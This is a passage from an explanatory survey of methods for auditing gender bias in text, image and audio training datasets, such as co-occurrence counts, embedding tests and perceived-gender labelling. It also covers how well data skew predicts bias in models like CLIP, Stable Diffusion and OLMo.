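In C4, female words occurred disproportionately with private places, and male words with public places or those with a masculine image. This fits the traditional association of men with public life and women with private life. Su and colleagues also compared the probabilities that six language models gave to "men" and "women" for each place, and only one model clearly separated public from private places. The models usually showed finer distinctions, such as associating kitchens with women and garages with men, although both are parts of a home. The models were not trained on C4 alone, so the comparison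 cannot show where their associations came from.

Real-world reference figures were even harder to find for places than for jobs, since nobody collects statistics on who is in kitchens or garages. For beauty salons, Su and colleagues found a Chicago survey in which 72% of women and 52% of men said they had used professional salon services. These figures do not give the proportion of women in a salon on an ordinary day, because women may go more often. Su and colleagues therefore treat such figures as illustrations, not benchmarks.

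### A corpus with balanced pronouns

Text in a dataset that includes equal numbers of men and women can still associate them with different things. GAP (Gendered Ambiguous Pronouns) contains 8,908 pairs of pronouns and names from Wikipedia, which developers use to test whether software can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its creators included equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, although about three-quarters of the pronouns in Wikipedia biographies are masculine.

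In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) then counted the words around the pronouns. Ten traits they classed as stereotypically female, such as "caring" and "gentle", occurred 170 times with feminine pronouns and 98 times with masculine ones. If the traits had no link with gender, each figure would be about 134.

The result is plausible but rough, because the ten traits include "patient" and "kind", and in an encyclopedia "patient" often means someone in hospital and "kind" often means "type". Zhang and colleagues also report PMIs as high as 1.62, for "librarian" and "caretaker" with feminine pronouns. When half the sentences are feminine, PMI cannot exceed 1 bit, so these values must come from some other way of counting, and the raw counts are a safer guide.

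Only text written for the purpose is entirely free of such associations. In Winogender, a set of 720 test sentences built from templates, each of 60 occupations appears equally often with "he", "she" and "they", so every PMI between a pronoun and an occupation is exactly zero.

### Word-embedding association tests

For several years, many researchers measured associations with word embeddings instead of direct counts. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program derives from the words around it in a corpus. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues drew attention to the gender stereotypes in these vectors with a paper called *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

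Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published the best-known tests in 2017. They measured the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. One of their tests compares a word *w*, such as "nurse", with eight female words and eight male ones:

score(*w*) = [ mean cos(*w*, female words) − mean cos(*w*, male words) ] / standard deviation of cos(*w*, all 16 words).

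A positive score means the word lies closer to the female words. Caliskan and colleagues compared each occupation's score with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States, to see whether the vectors reflected the workforce.

Valentini and colleagues repeated this experiment on Wikipedia with the same gendered words. Embeddings had no clear advantage in this test over differences in PMI, which require only counting. The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.71 with women's share of each occupation, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the PMI differences had a correlation of 0.69. The PMI correlation rose to 0.79 when the researchers gave less weight to uncertain estimates.

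Counts are also easier to check than embeddings. An investigator who finds a high PMI between two words can read the sentences that produced it. An embedding may place "engineer" near "he" because both occur near "beard" and "football", even if "engineer" and "he" rarely occur together. Indirect evidence like this is useful when data is scarce, since an embedding can draw on evidence from synonyms that a simple count would miss.

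Embedding tests have since lost favour. Thaler and colleagues cite findings that the scores may be a poor guide to how a system behaves in use, and that attempts to remove bias from the vectors sometimes only moved the bias elsewhere. The tests also assume that each word has one fixed vector, whereas modern language models compute a new representation of a word in each context.

### Arbitrary word lists and rare words

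Counts and embedding tests both depend on word lists. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, note that researchers almost always use such lists, known as seeds, to measure bias in text. They set out to reproduce the main critique of this practice, *Bad Seeds*, in which Antoniak and Mimno (2021) gathered the seeds from earlier research and recorded where they came from and why researchers had chosen them. Antoniak and Mimno found that researchers often reuse a list from one context in another, and that a list's biases and linguistic quirks can affect the measurement.

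Thaler et al. and Su et al. used the same 15 male words, including "nephew" and "grandson", in counts for two different subjects, jobs and places. The list contains "man" but not "men", so the phrase "the men on the engineering team" adds nothing to the male count.

Longer lists can introduce ambiguous words. Gadhia and colleagues extended theirs using an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the resulting lists include "miss" as a female word and "pop" as a male word. "Don't miss the bus" therefore counts as a mention of a woman, so they describe their totals as upper limits. Because both lists contain ambiguous words, the true female surplus could be larger or smaller than 7.7%.

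Lists of stereotyped target words involve even more judgement. Zhang and colleagues put "mentor" and "advisor" among the female roles and "expert" and "professional" among the male ones, and other people might well sort them differently. Researchers can repeat a count with several reasonable lists to see whether the conclusion holds, but they don't have to. According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), there is no standard for what evidence a bias measure needs before people can trust it, and studies have found many existing measures brittle, contradictory or unreliable.

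Rare words cause a different kind of error, which statistics can at least reveal. Valentini and colleagues show that, for words that make up a small part of the text, the log ratio has an approximate 95% confidence interval of

log ratio ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of times the word occurs with each gender, and the logarithm is natural instead of base 2. "Engineer", with counts of 160 and 40, is 2.67 times as likely to occur in a male sentence as in a female one, and the interval runs from about 1.9 to 3.8. The association with men is clearly more than chance.

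Suppose that "glazier" occurs in four male sentences and one female one. The ratio is again 2.67, but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 24, so the data are consistent with a strong association with women as well as an extreme one with men. If the word never occurs with women, the ratio is infinite. Valentini and colleagues ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences. Even a narrow interval can give false confidence, because the formula treats each occurrence as separate evidence, while most of the 160 male sentences could come from one novel about one engineer.

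### Whom the words refer to

A gendered word near an occupation may not describe the person who has that occupation. WinoBias, another set of test sentences, includes "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients." Here "she" refers to the physician, since the physician is the one with too many clients, but a simple count links "she" equally with "physician" and "secretary".

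Counting which words occur together would reveal no gender bias in WinoBias. Each occupation appears equally often with male and female pronouns, so its PMI is zero. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, half of the sentences follow the stereotype in whom the pronoun refers to, while the other half reverse it. The dataset's creators did this deliberately, but co-occurrence counts miss it because they don't measure whom a pronoun refers to.

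One remedy is to count only descriptions that belong to a particular person. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes a version of PMI based on the adjectives and verbs linked to a gendered person. In "She thanked the brilliant engineer", this version would link "thanked" to the woman, but not "brilliant". The paper also repeats an earlier warning that simple co-occurrence tends to over-generalise when a corpus mixes different kinds of text.

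Gadhia and colleagues used a different method for occupations. They gave a classifier the text around each mention of an occupation, such as "engineer", and had it label the person as male, female or neither. This method can connect "engineer" with a "she" two sentences later. But the classifier is a language model that learned from human text. If it tends to label an engineer as male when the text doesn't indicate gender, its own bias will appear in the results as bias in the dataset.

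Neither remedy fully accounts for what the writer means. "Sure, because she couldn't possibly be the engineer" is a sarcastic complaint about sexism, and "women make terrible engineers" may be a quotation in an article that condemns the idea. Both would add to a simple count of associations between women and engineering, as would a profile of a successful female engineer. An article that condemns a stereotype can therefore produce the same numbers as one that promotes it.

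The same weakness affects sincere descriptions. If a corpus mentioned equal numbers of male and female engineers but described every woman as "surprisingly competent", its association score for "engineer" would show no gender bias. An investigator would also have to count the adjectives or read a sample of the sentences to discover the representational harm.

### More than two genders and languages other than English

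Most word lists cover only women and men, though the formulas allow more categories. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) calculates PMI for three categories: male, female and other. Total variation distance also works with any number of categories.

For non-binary people, it is harder to find the right words to count and a suitable reference to compare the counts with. "They" can refer to a non-binary person, but more often it refers to several people or to someone whose gender the writer does not know. Counting the word does not separate these uses. The American labour statistics that Gadhia and colleagues used report only men and women, so they provide no expected share for anyone else.

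Counting even two genders is harder in some other languages. English shows gender mainly through pronouns and a few nouns, whereas every German noun has a grammatical gender, which may not match the gender of the person it describes. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "die Person" ("the person"), which is grammatically feminine even when the person is a man. A later pronoun will often be "sie", which means "she", and a translated word list would then record a woman. The list could make the same mistake when "sie" means "they".

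Masculine nouns create the opposite difficulty. "Ingenieurin" means a female engineer, but "Ingenieur" can mean either a male engineer or an engineer of any gender, a usage known as the generic masculine. If "Ingenieur" outnumbers "Ingenieurin" four to one, the text may be about men, or the writers may be using the generic masculine.

Gnadt and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted an English set of questions for testing bias in language models. They had to drop 13 question templates because they could not avoid gendered wording in German. In their own prompts they used both "die Person" (grammatically feminine) and "der Mensch" ("the human being", grammatically masculine), neither of which specifies the person's gender. Someone counting associations in existing German text cannot choose the nouns, and has to read a sample to estimate how often the masculine form refers to men.

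## Auditing image and audio datasets

Image and audio datasets are harder to audit for gender than text, where an investigator can count words such as "he" and "she", because they often don't record the gender of the people in them. Large image collections come mostly from web pages, with no record of who is in the pictures. Many pictures have only alt text, a short description that a website supplies for people who cannot see them, and a description such as "Engineer inspects bridge" does not reveal whether the engineer is a woman. Similarly, the transcript of a recording gives a speaker's words but seldom the speaker's gender.

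Auditors have to create gender labels before they can count anything, and mistakes in the labels carry over into the counts. People can label a few thousand photographs by eye, but auditors need a program to label hundreds of millions, and that program may itself have learned stereotypes.

### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with their alt text. Developers use it to train models that match pictures with words or generate pictures from a description. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every person in the collection. LAION-400M lists the pictures' web addresses, some of which stop working over time, so their copy holds about 91% of the original pictures.

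Girrbach and colleagues first used a detection program to draw a box around each person in the images. They set it to keep doubtful cases, because they could discard a false box later but could not recover a person the program had missed. It drew 276.8 million boxes. In a manual check of 200 images, 82.5% were correct, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and in 7.5% the program had missed someone. A detector that missed more women than men would skew every later count, so they also tested it on two collections with human labels. It detected men slightly more reliably in one and women slightly more reliably in the other.

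Gender is hard to judge when a person takes up only a few pixels. To find the smallest usable size, the researchers shrank 1,286 pictures in steps and compared automatic labels with human ones. At 30 pixels on the shorter side, the better of two models matched the human labels 90% of the time. The researchers discarded all smaller boxes, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

Next they took a sample of 3 million boxes and asked three AI models that can interpret pictures the same multiple-choice question about each one. The possible answers were a male person, a female person, both, or no clear gender. The models had different training data, which made them less likely to make the same mistakes. All three gave the same answer of male, female or unclear for about 2.2 million boxes.

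Girrbach and colleagues selected 100,000 boxes from the sample, 25,000 for each answer. Nearly all had a unanimous label, but unanimous agreement on "both" was so rare that they accepted two votes out of three for about 6,000 boxes. They used 80% of the selection to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled all 199.9 million boxes.

The classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on boxes held back for testing. This overstates its accuracy, because the models had already agreed on nearly all of those boxes, so few were difficult. Against human labels in two other collections, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Two people also labelled 648 of the LAION pictures. The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the people saw no clear sign of one, for instance by relying on clothing when most of the person was out of sight. This could exaggerate the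 stereotypes an audit is meant to measure. For example, labelling a half-hidden figure in a football shirt as male would add to the audit's count of men pictured with football.

### What the labels show

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The difference in how often men and women appear is modest, but the differences in what they appear with are larger.

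Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "suspect". They set aside pictures with mixed or unclear gender and calculated the relative change in each group's share:

Δ = (share in pictures with crime words / share in the whole collection) − 1.

For men, Δ was 0.57, so they appeared with crime words 57% more often than expected. If half the people in the collection were men, men would make up about 79% of those appearing with crime words. People the researchers' ethnicity classifier labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with crime words 206% more often than expected, and those it labelled as Black appeared with them 51% more often.

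These figures do not mean that the captions call the men criminals, because a caption with "arrest" may describe the police officer in the picture, just as a pronoun near "engineer" may refer to somebody else. The list also includes "battery", which in an online shop usually means a power source. The reference distribution is the collection's own average, and a comparison with criminal convictions, most of which involve men, might show a much smaller skew or none.

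Captions of women were also more positive than captions of men. Girrbach and colleagues used VADER, a program that uses a word list to rate the emotional tone of text from −1 to 1. Among captions that were not neutral, 21% of those for women were negative, compared with 33% of those for men, and the average scores were 0.12 for women and 0.06 for men. Sentiment classifiers trained on examples gave the same overall result.

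To see what people were doing in the collection's pictures, Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model describe each person. They then trained sparse autoencoders to find recurring patterns in the descriptions, matched the patterns to a list of 2,392 topics, and ranked the topics by PMI for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The top topics included beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers and weddings for White women, and ice hockey, motor racing, management and finance for White men.

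A caption can easily be positive and still reflect an old stereotype about women's roles, as in "Beautiful bride with gorgeous flowers". A sentiment score measures whether the words are pleasant, while a list of topics shows which roles people have, so neither can replace the other.

A person also has to interpret the topic lists. "Curling" ranks second for Black women, probably because the descriptions mention curly hair rather than because the pictures show the winter sport. Girrbach and colleagues could not explain why "volcanic eruption" ranks third.

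### What people find when they look

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) audited LAION-400M soon after its release by typing ordinary words into a search tool for the dataset. Words with even a weak connection to women, such as "aunty", "mummy" and "Latina", returned pornographic pictures, and some results showed rape.

A search tool can give a distorted impression of a collection because it shows only a selection of the matches. Birhane and colleagues therefore also searched the text of all 413.9 million entries. They found 34,516 captions with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin. In 34.1% of these entries, the caption or web address contained at least one of seven terms such as "porn", "sex" and "hot". The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun".

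These percentages are rough because a simple search for "hot" also finds "hotel" and "photo" unless the searcher asks for whole words. The collection came with safety flags that a program had assigned based on the pictures. The program rated 79% of the suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the flag is unreliable, but some of the disagreement between the flag and their word search could also come from innocent pictures that the search caught by mistake.

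Birhane and colleagues also showed how a skew can enter while a dataset is being built. LAION's creators used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text match, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one that called her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. The filter would have discarded the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. A single constructed example does not show how often this happened, but it identifies a mechanism that nobody could discover by counting the pictures that remained.

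A larger dataset does not necessarily contain a smaller share of such material. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, a successor with about two billion pictures. The percentage of captions that scored above 0.5 was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en. The lowest plausible figure for LAION-2B-en was about 12% above the highest for LAION-400M. The classifier detects racism as well as misogyny, so these figures do not show how much of the increase was misogyny.

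The researchers read individual captions and found text about sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive pictures. A filter that examines only the picture would let these entries through, and an audit like Girrbach and colleagues' would add each one to its count of women.

Close reading can also reveal how somebody took a picture. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, audited ImageNet, a collection that helped start modern image recognition. They used programs to estimate the age and gender of the people in each category and how sexual the pictures were. Five categories stood out, including bikinis, miniskirts and bras. The researchers then checked the pictures by eye and confirmed 62 as misogynistic, among them photographs taken up women's skirts and photographs of women on beaches taken without their consent. A gender classifier is unlikely to distinguish these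 beach photographs from holiday photographs that women chose to publish.

Sixty-two pictures found by manual inspection are enough to demonstrate a wrong, but they are little evidence about a collection of more than a million. People also tend to find what they search for. The auditors who typed in "aunty" and "Latina" were looking for the mistreatment of women, and their searches could not have revealed that men appear unusually often with crime words, which only a count with a baseline could show. The ImageNet audit sensibly combined the methods, using programs to narrow the search and people to judge the results.

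The work is also unpleasant. Birhane and colleagues report nausea and headaches from examining LAION-400M, and they worked away from their offices to avoid exposing co-workers to the images. A few examples can have more effect than a table of percentages. The creators of Tiny Images, another dataset, withdrew it after news coverage of Prabhu and Birhane's findings, which included racist slurs used as labels.

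### Women in audio datasets

Audio datasets have received less scrutiny. For *Sound Check* (2025), Agnew, Barnett and colleagues identified 175 datasets of speech, music and other sounds in research papers on audio AI from May 2023 to May 2024. They analysed transcripts from nine of the largest and most widely used, and two or three of the researchers also listened to samples from seven.

In most of the nine datasets, "man" occurred between two and ten times as often as "woman". The exception was Mozilla Common Voice, for which volunteers read sentences aloud. Agnew and colleagues also compared each word's PMI with "woman" and with "man". Words for women were more strongly associated with family and childcare, and with "baby", "beauty" and a common sexist insult. Words for men were more strongly associated with "dead" and "power". "Nonbinary" occurred only 24 times, too few to compare.

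Part of the imbalance may come from the age of the material. LibriVox, one of the nine, consists of volunteers' readings of out-of-copyright books, many of them more than a century old. Writers of that period often used "man" to mean people in general, so the ratio probably overstates how often the books refer to male individuals. The books' old-fashioned gender roles matter more. Of the 59 speech papers in the review, 35 mentioned LibriVox or a dataset derived from it, so many developers could be training their models on the gender roles in Victorian novels.

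Transcripts show who is spoken about, but they don't reliably show the speaker's gender. For example, a woman reading a novel about sailors adds many male words to the transcript, even though the recording is of a female voice. Agnew and colleagues therefore had to rely on documentation to find out how many women speak. Only three of the nine datasets recorded speakers' gender, and two of those allowed only male or female.

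Existing tags are inconsistent, so they are a poor substitute for listening. When the researchers listened to clips from AudioSet, a collection of ten-second YouTube clips, they found one song tagged "Music" and a similar one tagged "Music, Singing, female singing, musical instrument". Counting female singers by tag would miss an unknown number of them.

### Planning an audit with the SoUnD framework

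*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) offers a planning method for choosing among the many possible analyses of unlabelled data. The name refers to social representation in unstructured data, and the method applies to text and pictures as well as sound. It divides the work into three questions: who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated. Auditors start with general questions, such as whether the data shows people at all, and move to more specific ones only if the answers justify it.

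For each analysis, the auditor notes what it examines, how much effort it takes, what other tools it depends on, what it found and what to do about it. Suppose the software company that drafts job advertisements wants to illustrate them, and is considering 2 million workplace photographs with captions. Its plan might look like this:

| Question | What the analysis examines | What it depends on | Effort | Possible action |
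|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many women and men are in the pictures? | Labels that a program infers | A person detector, a gender classifier and a human check | High | Report the split, or collect more pictures. |
| How many captions mention engineering? | The captions themselves | A word list | Low | Drop the collection if there are too few. |
| How often do women appear in pictures with those captions? | Inferred labels and captions | Everything above | Low, once the labels exist | Rebalance the pictures, or test the finished product for the same skew. |

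The second column is particularly useful for gender because it shows which results come directly from the data and which depend on another program's judgement and may contain its biases.

Díaz and colleagues applied the method to LAION-400M and found that terms for queer people often appeared with sexual content. The three leading topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic. Filtering out sexual material would reduce these demeaning depictions, but it could also remove nearly half of the entries that mention some of these groups, leaving them hardly depicted at all. Díaz and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who filter may also need to rebalance the dataset.

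The framework has no fixed list of identities, because the relevant groups and the words for them vary by place and change over time. It also doesn't define how much skew is acceptable.

### The dispute over perceived gender

Many of these audits classify people's gender from their appearance, a practice that some of the auditors themselves condemn. Prabhu and Birhane call it "scientifically flawed" and open to abuse, in a footnote to an audit that used it. A classifier with only male and female categories leaves out non-binary people and may mislabel anyone whose appearance doesn't fit the patterns it uses to identify men and women. An auditor who applies it to millions of pictures repeats, on a large scale, the stereotyping that the audit is supposed to expose.

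Girrbach and colleagues accept much of this criticism, acknowledging that their labels can misgender people, contribute to the erasure of non-binary people and make current social norms look like objective data. They respond that the labels record only perceived gender, that their conclusions are about groups and not individuals, and that the collection is too large to label by hand. They also argue that without labels, researchers could not trace a model's stereotypes to its training data.

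This defence works well for claims about depiction. If most people would see a man in a picture captioned "engineer", then the picture presents engineering as a man's job, whatever the person's own identity. The defence is weaker for claims about inclusion, such as how many women or non-binary people the collection contains. Girrbach and colleagues justify their two categories partly by noting that human annotators of another collection labelled less than 1% of people "nonbinary". But non-binary people have no standard appearance, so the low figure may reflect what annotators can see more than who was in the pictures.

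Girrbach and colleagues' safeguards include an "unclear" category for doubtful cases. They also require other researchers to request the gender and ethnicity labels and the classifiers, and to agree not to use them for purposes such as surveillance or profiling. Prabhu and Birhane showed that the risk is real when they used a commercial face-search service to identify women in ImageNet's voyeuristic pictures. However, the restriction does not cover the AI-written descriptions, which Girrbach and colleagues planned to release publicly, even though many of them begin with whether the person is a woman or a man.

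Dataset creators who record volunteers can ask for their gender instead of guessing it. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) examines whether speakers provided their own gender labels, and whether they could use their own words or had to choose from a list. Girrbach and colleagues recommend self-identification for future image collections too, though it is hardly possible for pictures scraped from the web. Self-identified gender also measures something different from perceived gender. A trans man whom strangers take for a woman should count as a man when counting who is included, but a model trained on his photograph may still associate the caption with women.

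## Testing how far training data explains a model's bias

Counting the gendered associations in a dataset shows what a model could learn from it, but the finished model may weaken, copy or exaggerate them. Bias transfer is the degree to which a skew in training data reappears in the trained model. To measure it, researchers compare the skew in the data with the skew in the model for the same jobs or other categories. This requires access to the training data, so they mostly study models whose developers have published it.

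### Fitting a line

Researchers first measure each category's skew in the data, such as the share of women in pictures whose captions mention an engineer. They then measure the model's skew for the same category, such as the share of women when it generates 100 pictures of an engineer. Each category becomes a point on a graph, and the researchers fit a straight line through the points:

*ŷ* = *a* + *bx*.

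Here *x* is a category's skew in the data and *ŷ* is the skew that the line predicts for the model. The usual measure of how well the line fits is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)².

In this formula, *y* is the model's actual skew for a category, *ȳ* is its average skew, and the sums run over all categories. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line, and 0 if knowing the skew in the data does not improve the prediction.

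### CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to test CLIP models and Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their main list of categories came from earlier research on image searches and included "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They kept the 2,261 categories that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. They measured the skew in the data as the share of women among captioned pictures that showed only women or only men.

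CLIP represents words and pictures as vectors and does not generate images in which people can be counted, so the researchers adapted the word-embedding test. They compared each category's vector with the vectors of pictures of women and men. R² was 0.71 when these pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other image sets. The model and its training data were the same in all three tests, so the choice of test pictures alone changed R² considerably.

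For each category, the researchers repeatedly gave Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor" until they had 100 pictures that showed exactly one person of clear gender, or had made 500 attempts. R² was 0.64 for one version of the model and 0.63 for another.

Two features of this test make its result less certain. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues assume has similar proportions to LAION-400M. Also, the AI model that labelled the generated pictures was one of the three that had labelled the sample of training pictures. If it tends to label anyone in a hard hat as a man, it will skew both measurements in the same direction and make the data look like a better predictor than it is.

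The line fitted poorly for two short lists, 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. But nearly all the crime words were associated more with men in both the data and CLIP, so R² can be low even when a model and its data are biased in the same general direction.

### Why R² is not the share of bias that data causes

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their results by saying that direct associations in the data can linearly predict 60–70% of the models' gender bias. It would be easy to conclude that the data causes 60–70% of the bias and the model adds the rest, but R² does not measure this. Suppose that three invented models have learned from the same dataset, and that women make up these shares of the people in the data and in each model's output:

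| Job | Data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 20% | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| Programmer | 30% | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Doctor | 50% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Teacher | 70% | 55% | 85% | 60% |
| Nurse | 80% | 65% | 95% | 65% |
| Average | 50% | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| R² | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

R² is 1 for every model because a straight line predicts each one's output perfectly from the data. Yet model A shows 15 percentage points fewer women than the data in every job, model B shows 15 points more, and model C halves the differences between jobs. R² measures only how well the data predicts the differences between jobs in a model's output. Checking whether a model shows too few women overall requires comparing its average with the data's. The slope *b* shows whether the model exaggerates or reduces the differences between jobs.

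Girrbach and colleagues found many categories in which most of the training pictures showed women but most of the pictures generated by Stable Diffusion showed men. In CLIP, categories with roughly equal numbers of women and men in the data also tended to lean male.

A good fit does not prove that the data caused the bias. Early versions of Stable Diffusion process prompts with part of a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on a different, private collection. If both collections contain the same stereotypes, counts from LAION-400M will predict some bias that Stable Diffusion acquired from OpenAI's collection.

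The unexplained 30–40% also doesn't measure what the model added, because some of it may come from labelling errors and some from patterns in the data that a simple count misses. For example, "welder" might seldom appear in captions of people but often appear alongside "mechanic", and a model could then transfer the male association from "mechanic" to "welder". Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points, so Girrbach and colleagues consider such indirect associations a more promising explanation than a nonlinear relationship.

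### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo

Thaler and colleagues compared their counts from Dolma with the output of OLMo 7B, a language model trained on that corpus. They tested the base model, which had only gone through pretraining, and two versions with post-training. The SFT (supervised fine-tuning) version was trained on example answers, and the Instruct version was trained on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

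The researchers gave each model 23 prompts for each of the 220 occupations, such as "On a typical day, the engineer ..." for the base model. They generated more than three million responses and kept those that used words for only one gender.

The base model's output followed the corpus closely. Jobs that appeared mostly with men in Dolma also appeared mostly with men in the output, but women's share was even smaller, as with model A in the table. The average stereotypical association score, measured against an even split, rose from 0.25 in the corpus to 0.35 in the output. For construction and extraction jobs, it rose from 0.37 to 0.43.

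Both post-trained versions, SFT and Instruct, mentioned women more often than the base model did. SFT had an average score of 0.21. Instruct had 0.25, the same as the corpus, but the corpus leans towards men and Instruct towards women, which the unsigned score does not show. In the healthcare support sector, the score rose from an almost even 0.02 in the base model's output to 0.37 in Instruct's.

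Post-training reduced the correlation between women's shares of occupations in the Dolma corpus and in the model's output from strong to moderate or low, but the stereotyped ordering of jobs remained. Women's shares in the output rose in most occupations, but they rose less in traditionally male ones, and manual jobs still had the lowest shares.

The fine-tuning data offers no simple explanation for the increase. In the SFT examples, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male, so the data was more balanced than Dolma but still leaned towards men. In the pairs of answers used for Instruct, the rejected answers had a larger gender imbalance on average (20.4%) than the accepted ones (12.8%). Training the model to avoid answers like the rejected ones may have pushed it towards mentioning women. This could explain a move towards balance, but it is less clear why Instruct went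 past the balance point.

The prompts may also have caused some of the difference between the models. The base model completed unfinished sentences, while the other two answered questions, because a base model does not respond coherently to instructions. Within each model, the type of prompt and the settings for generating text explained less than 3% of the variation. But this check compared neutral, positive and negative prompts, so it cannot show how much of the difference between models comes from asking a question instead of starting a sentence.

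### Three stages of post-training in OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues examined a newer model, OLMo 3, after pretraining and after each of three stages of post-training. The first stage used example answers, the second used pairs of better and worse answers, and the third used tasks whose results a program can check. At each point, the model wrote short life stories about people in 15 occupations. The prompts stated each person's job and whether they had attended university, but left the model to fill in the gender.

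A classifier labelled the gender of the main character in 9,600 stories. In a separate set of stories whose prompts stated the gender, its labels were correct 90.5% of the time.

The odds of a story about a woman are the probability that the character is a woman divided by the probability that the character is a man. Compared with the base model, these odds were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model wrote about women in half its stories about a particular job, that share would rise to about 70%, 73% and 76% after the three stages.

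There is strong evidence that post-training increased the number of women, but weaker evidence that the later stages added to the effect. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 1.72–3.11 for the first stage, 1.65–4.65 for the second and 2.14–4.62 for the third.

The character's job mattered far more than the stage of training. The odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, but only 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. These figures come from a statistical model in which each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every job, so it cannot test whether the ordering of jobs changed between stages. The separate results for each job are better evidence, and they show that the most male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have a female character.

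Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither the 7.7% surplus of female words in the first stage's data nor its mostly male occupations explains the large increase in female characters. The data could still be responsible, because their classifier checked the gender of people in each occupation only in the users' messages, while fine-tuning normally teaches a model to write the replies. If those replies included many stories about women, the count by occupation would have missed them.

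The trained models wrote more female characters, but their stories about women gained less variety than their stories about men. When the prompt stated the character's gender, the content of stories about men was more varied than in the base model after every training stage, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 standard deviations after the first stage and too small to distinguish from chance after the other two.

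### The ordering of jobs and the overall level

Both OLMo studies found that post-training raises female attribution overall, but that male-dominated jobs still have the lowest levels. The base version of OLMo 7B showed even fewer women than Dolma, where women's shares were already mostly below those in labour statistics. But the base version of OLMo 3 showed more women than labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered.

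The models had different pretraining data, which may explain part of this difference. The prompts also asked for different kinds of text. "On a typical day, the engineer ..." reads like the start of a description of engineers in general, where many writers use "he" by default. The OLMo 3 prompt asked for a personal story and mentioned name, gender and ethnicity as details to fill in, so the model had to invent a particular person. Running both sets of prompts on both base models would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

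Even an irrelevant detail in a prompt can change the gender a model chooses. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) gave nine models, none of them OLMo, sentences such as "Someone walked past a flower shop" and asked for the person's likely gender. When the scene included something stereotypically female, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral scene. Across male and female stereotypes, being near the place or object had 73% as much effect as using it. Mentioning a hospital or a building site in a test's prompt could therefore shift the result for every job tested.

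A developer who reports only the average share of women could conclude that post-training has removed the bias, even if nearly every carpenter is still a man. Reporting only how jobs rank by share of women would hide a model's tendency to make almost every character a woman in jobs that both sexes commonly do. The pretraining data predicted this ranking well for the first OLMo base model, but the average share of women depends on later training and probably on the prompt.

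### Speech translation

Counts from the training data are less useful for predicting which gender a model will choose when the input contains better evidence of gender. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, studied models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, a model must choose between "diventata" for a woman and "diventato" for a man. The speaker's voice may reveal their gender even though the English words do not.

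Conti and colleagues chose models trained on a single public collection, so they could count the masculine and feminine forms of every word. On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the occurrences. A model that simply copied the data word by word would always choose the more common form, but the most accurate model did so in only 56–59% of cases, depending on the language. At least 85% of the feminine forms it chose were rarer in the data than their masculine equivalents.

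Many of these departures from the training data were correct. The model chose the right form for 77–81% of feminine terms and 91–94% of masculine ones. When the researchers removed the information from the audio so that the model could not use the speaker's voice, it gave masculine forms an average probability of 74–81%, higher than their share of the training data. Conti and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general preference for masculine forms rather than a separate masculine–feminine split for each word.

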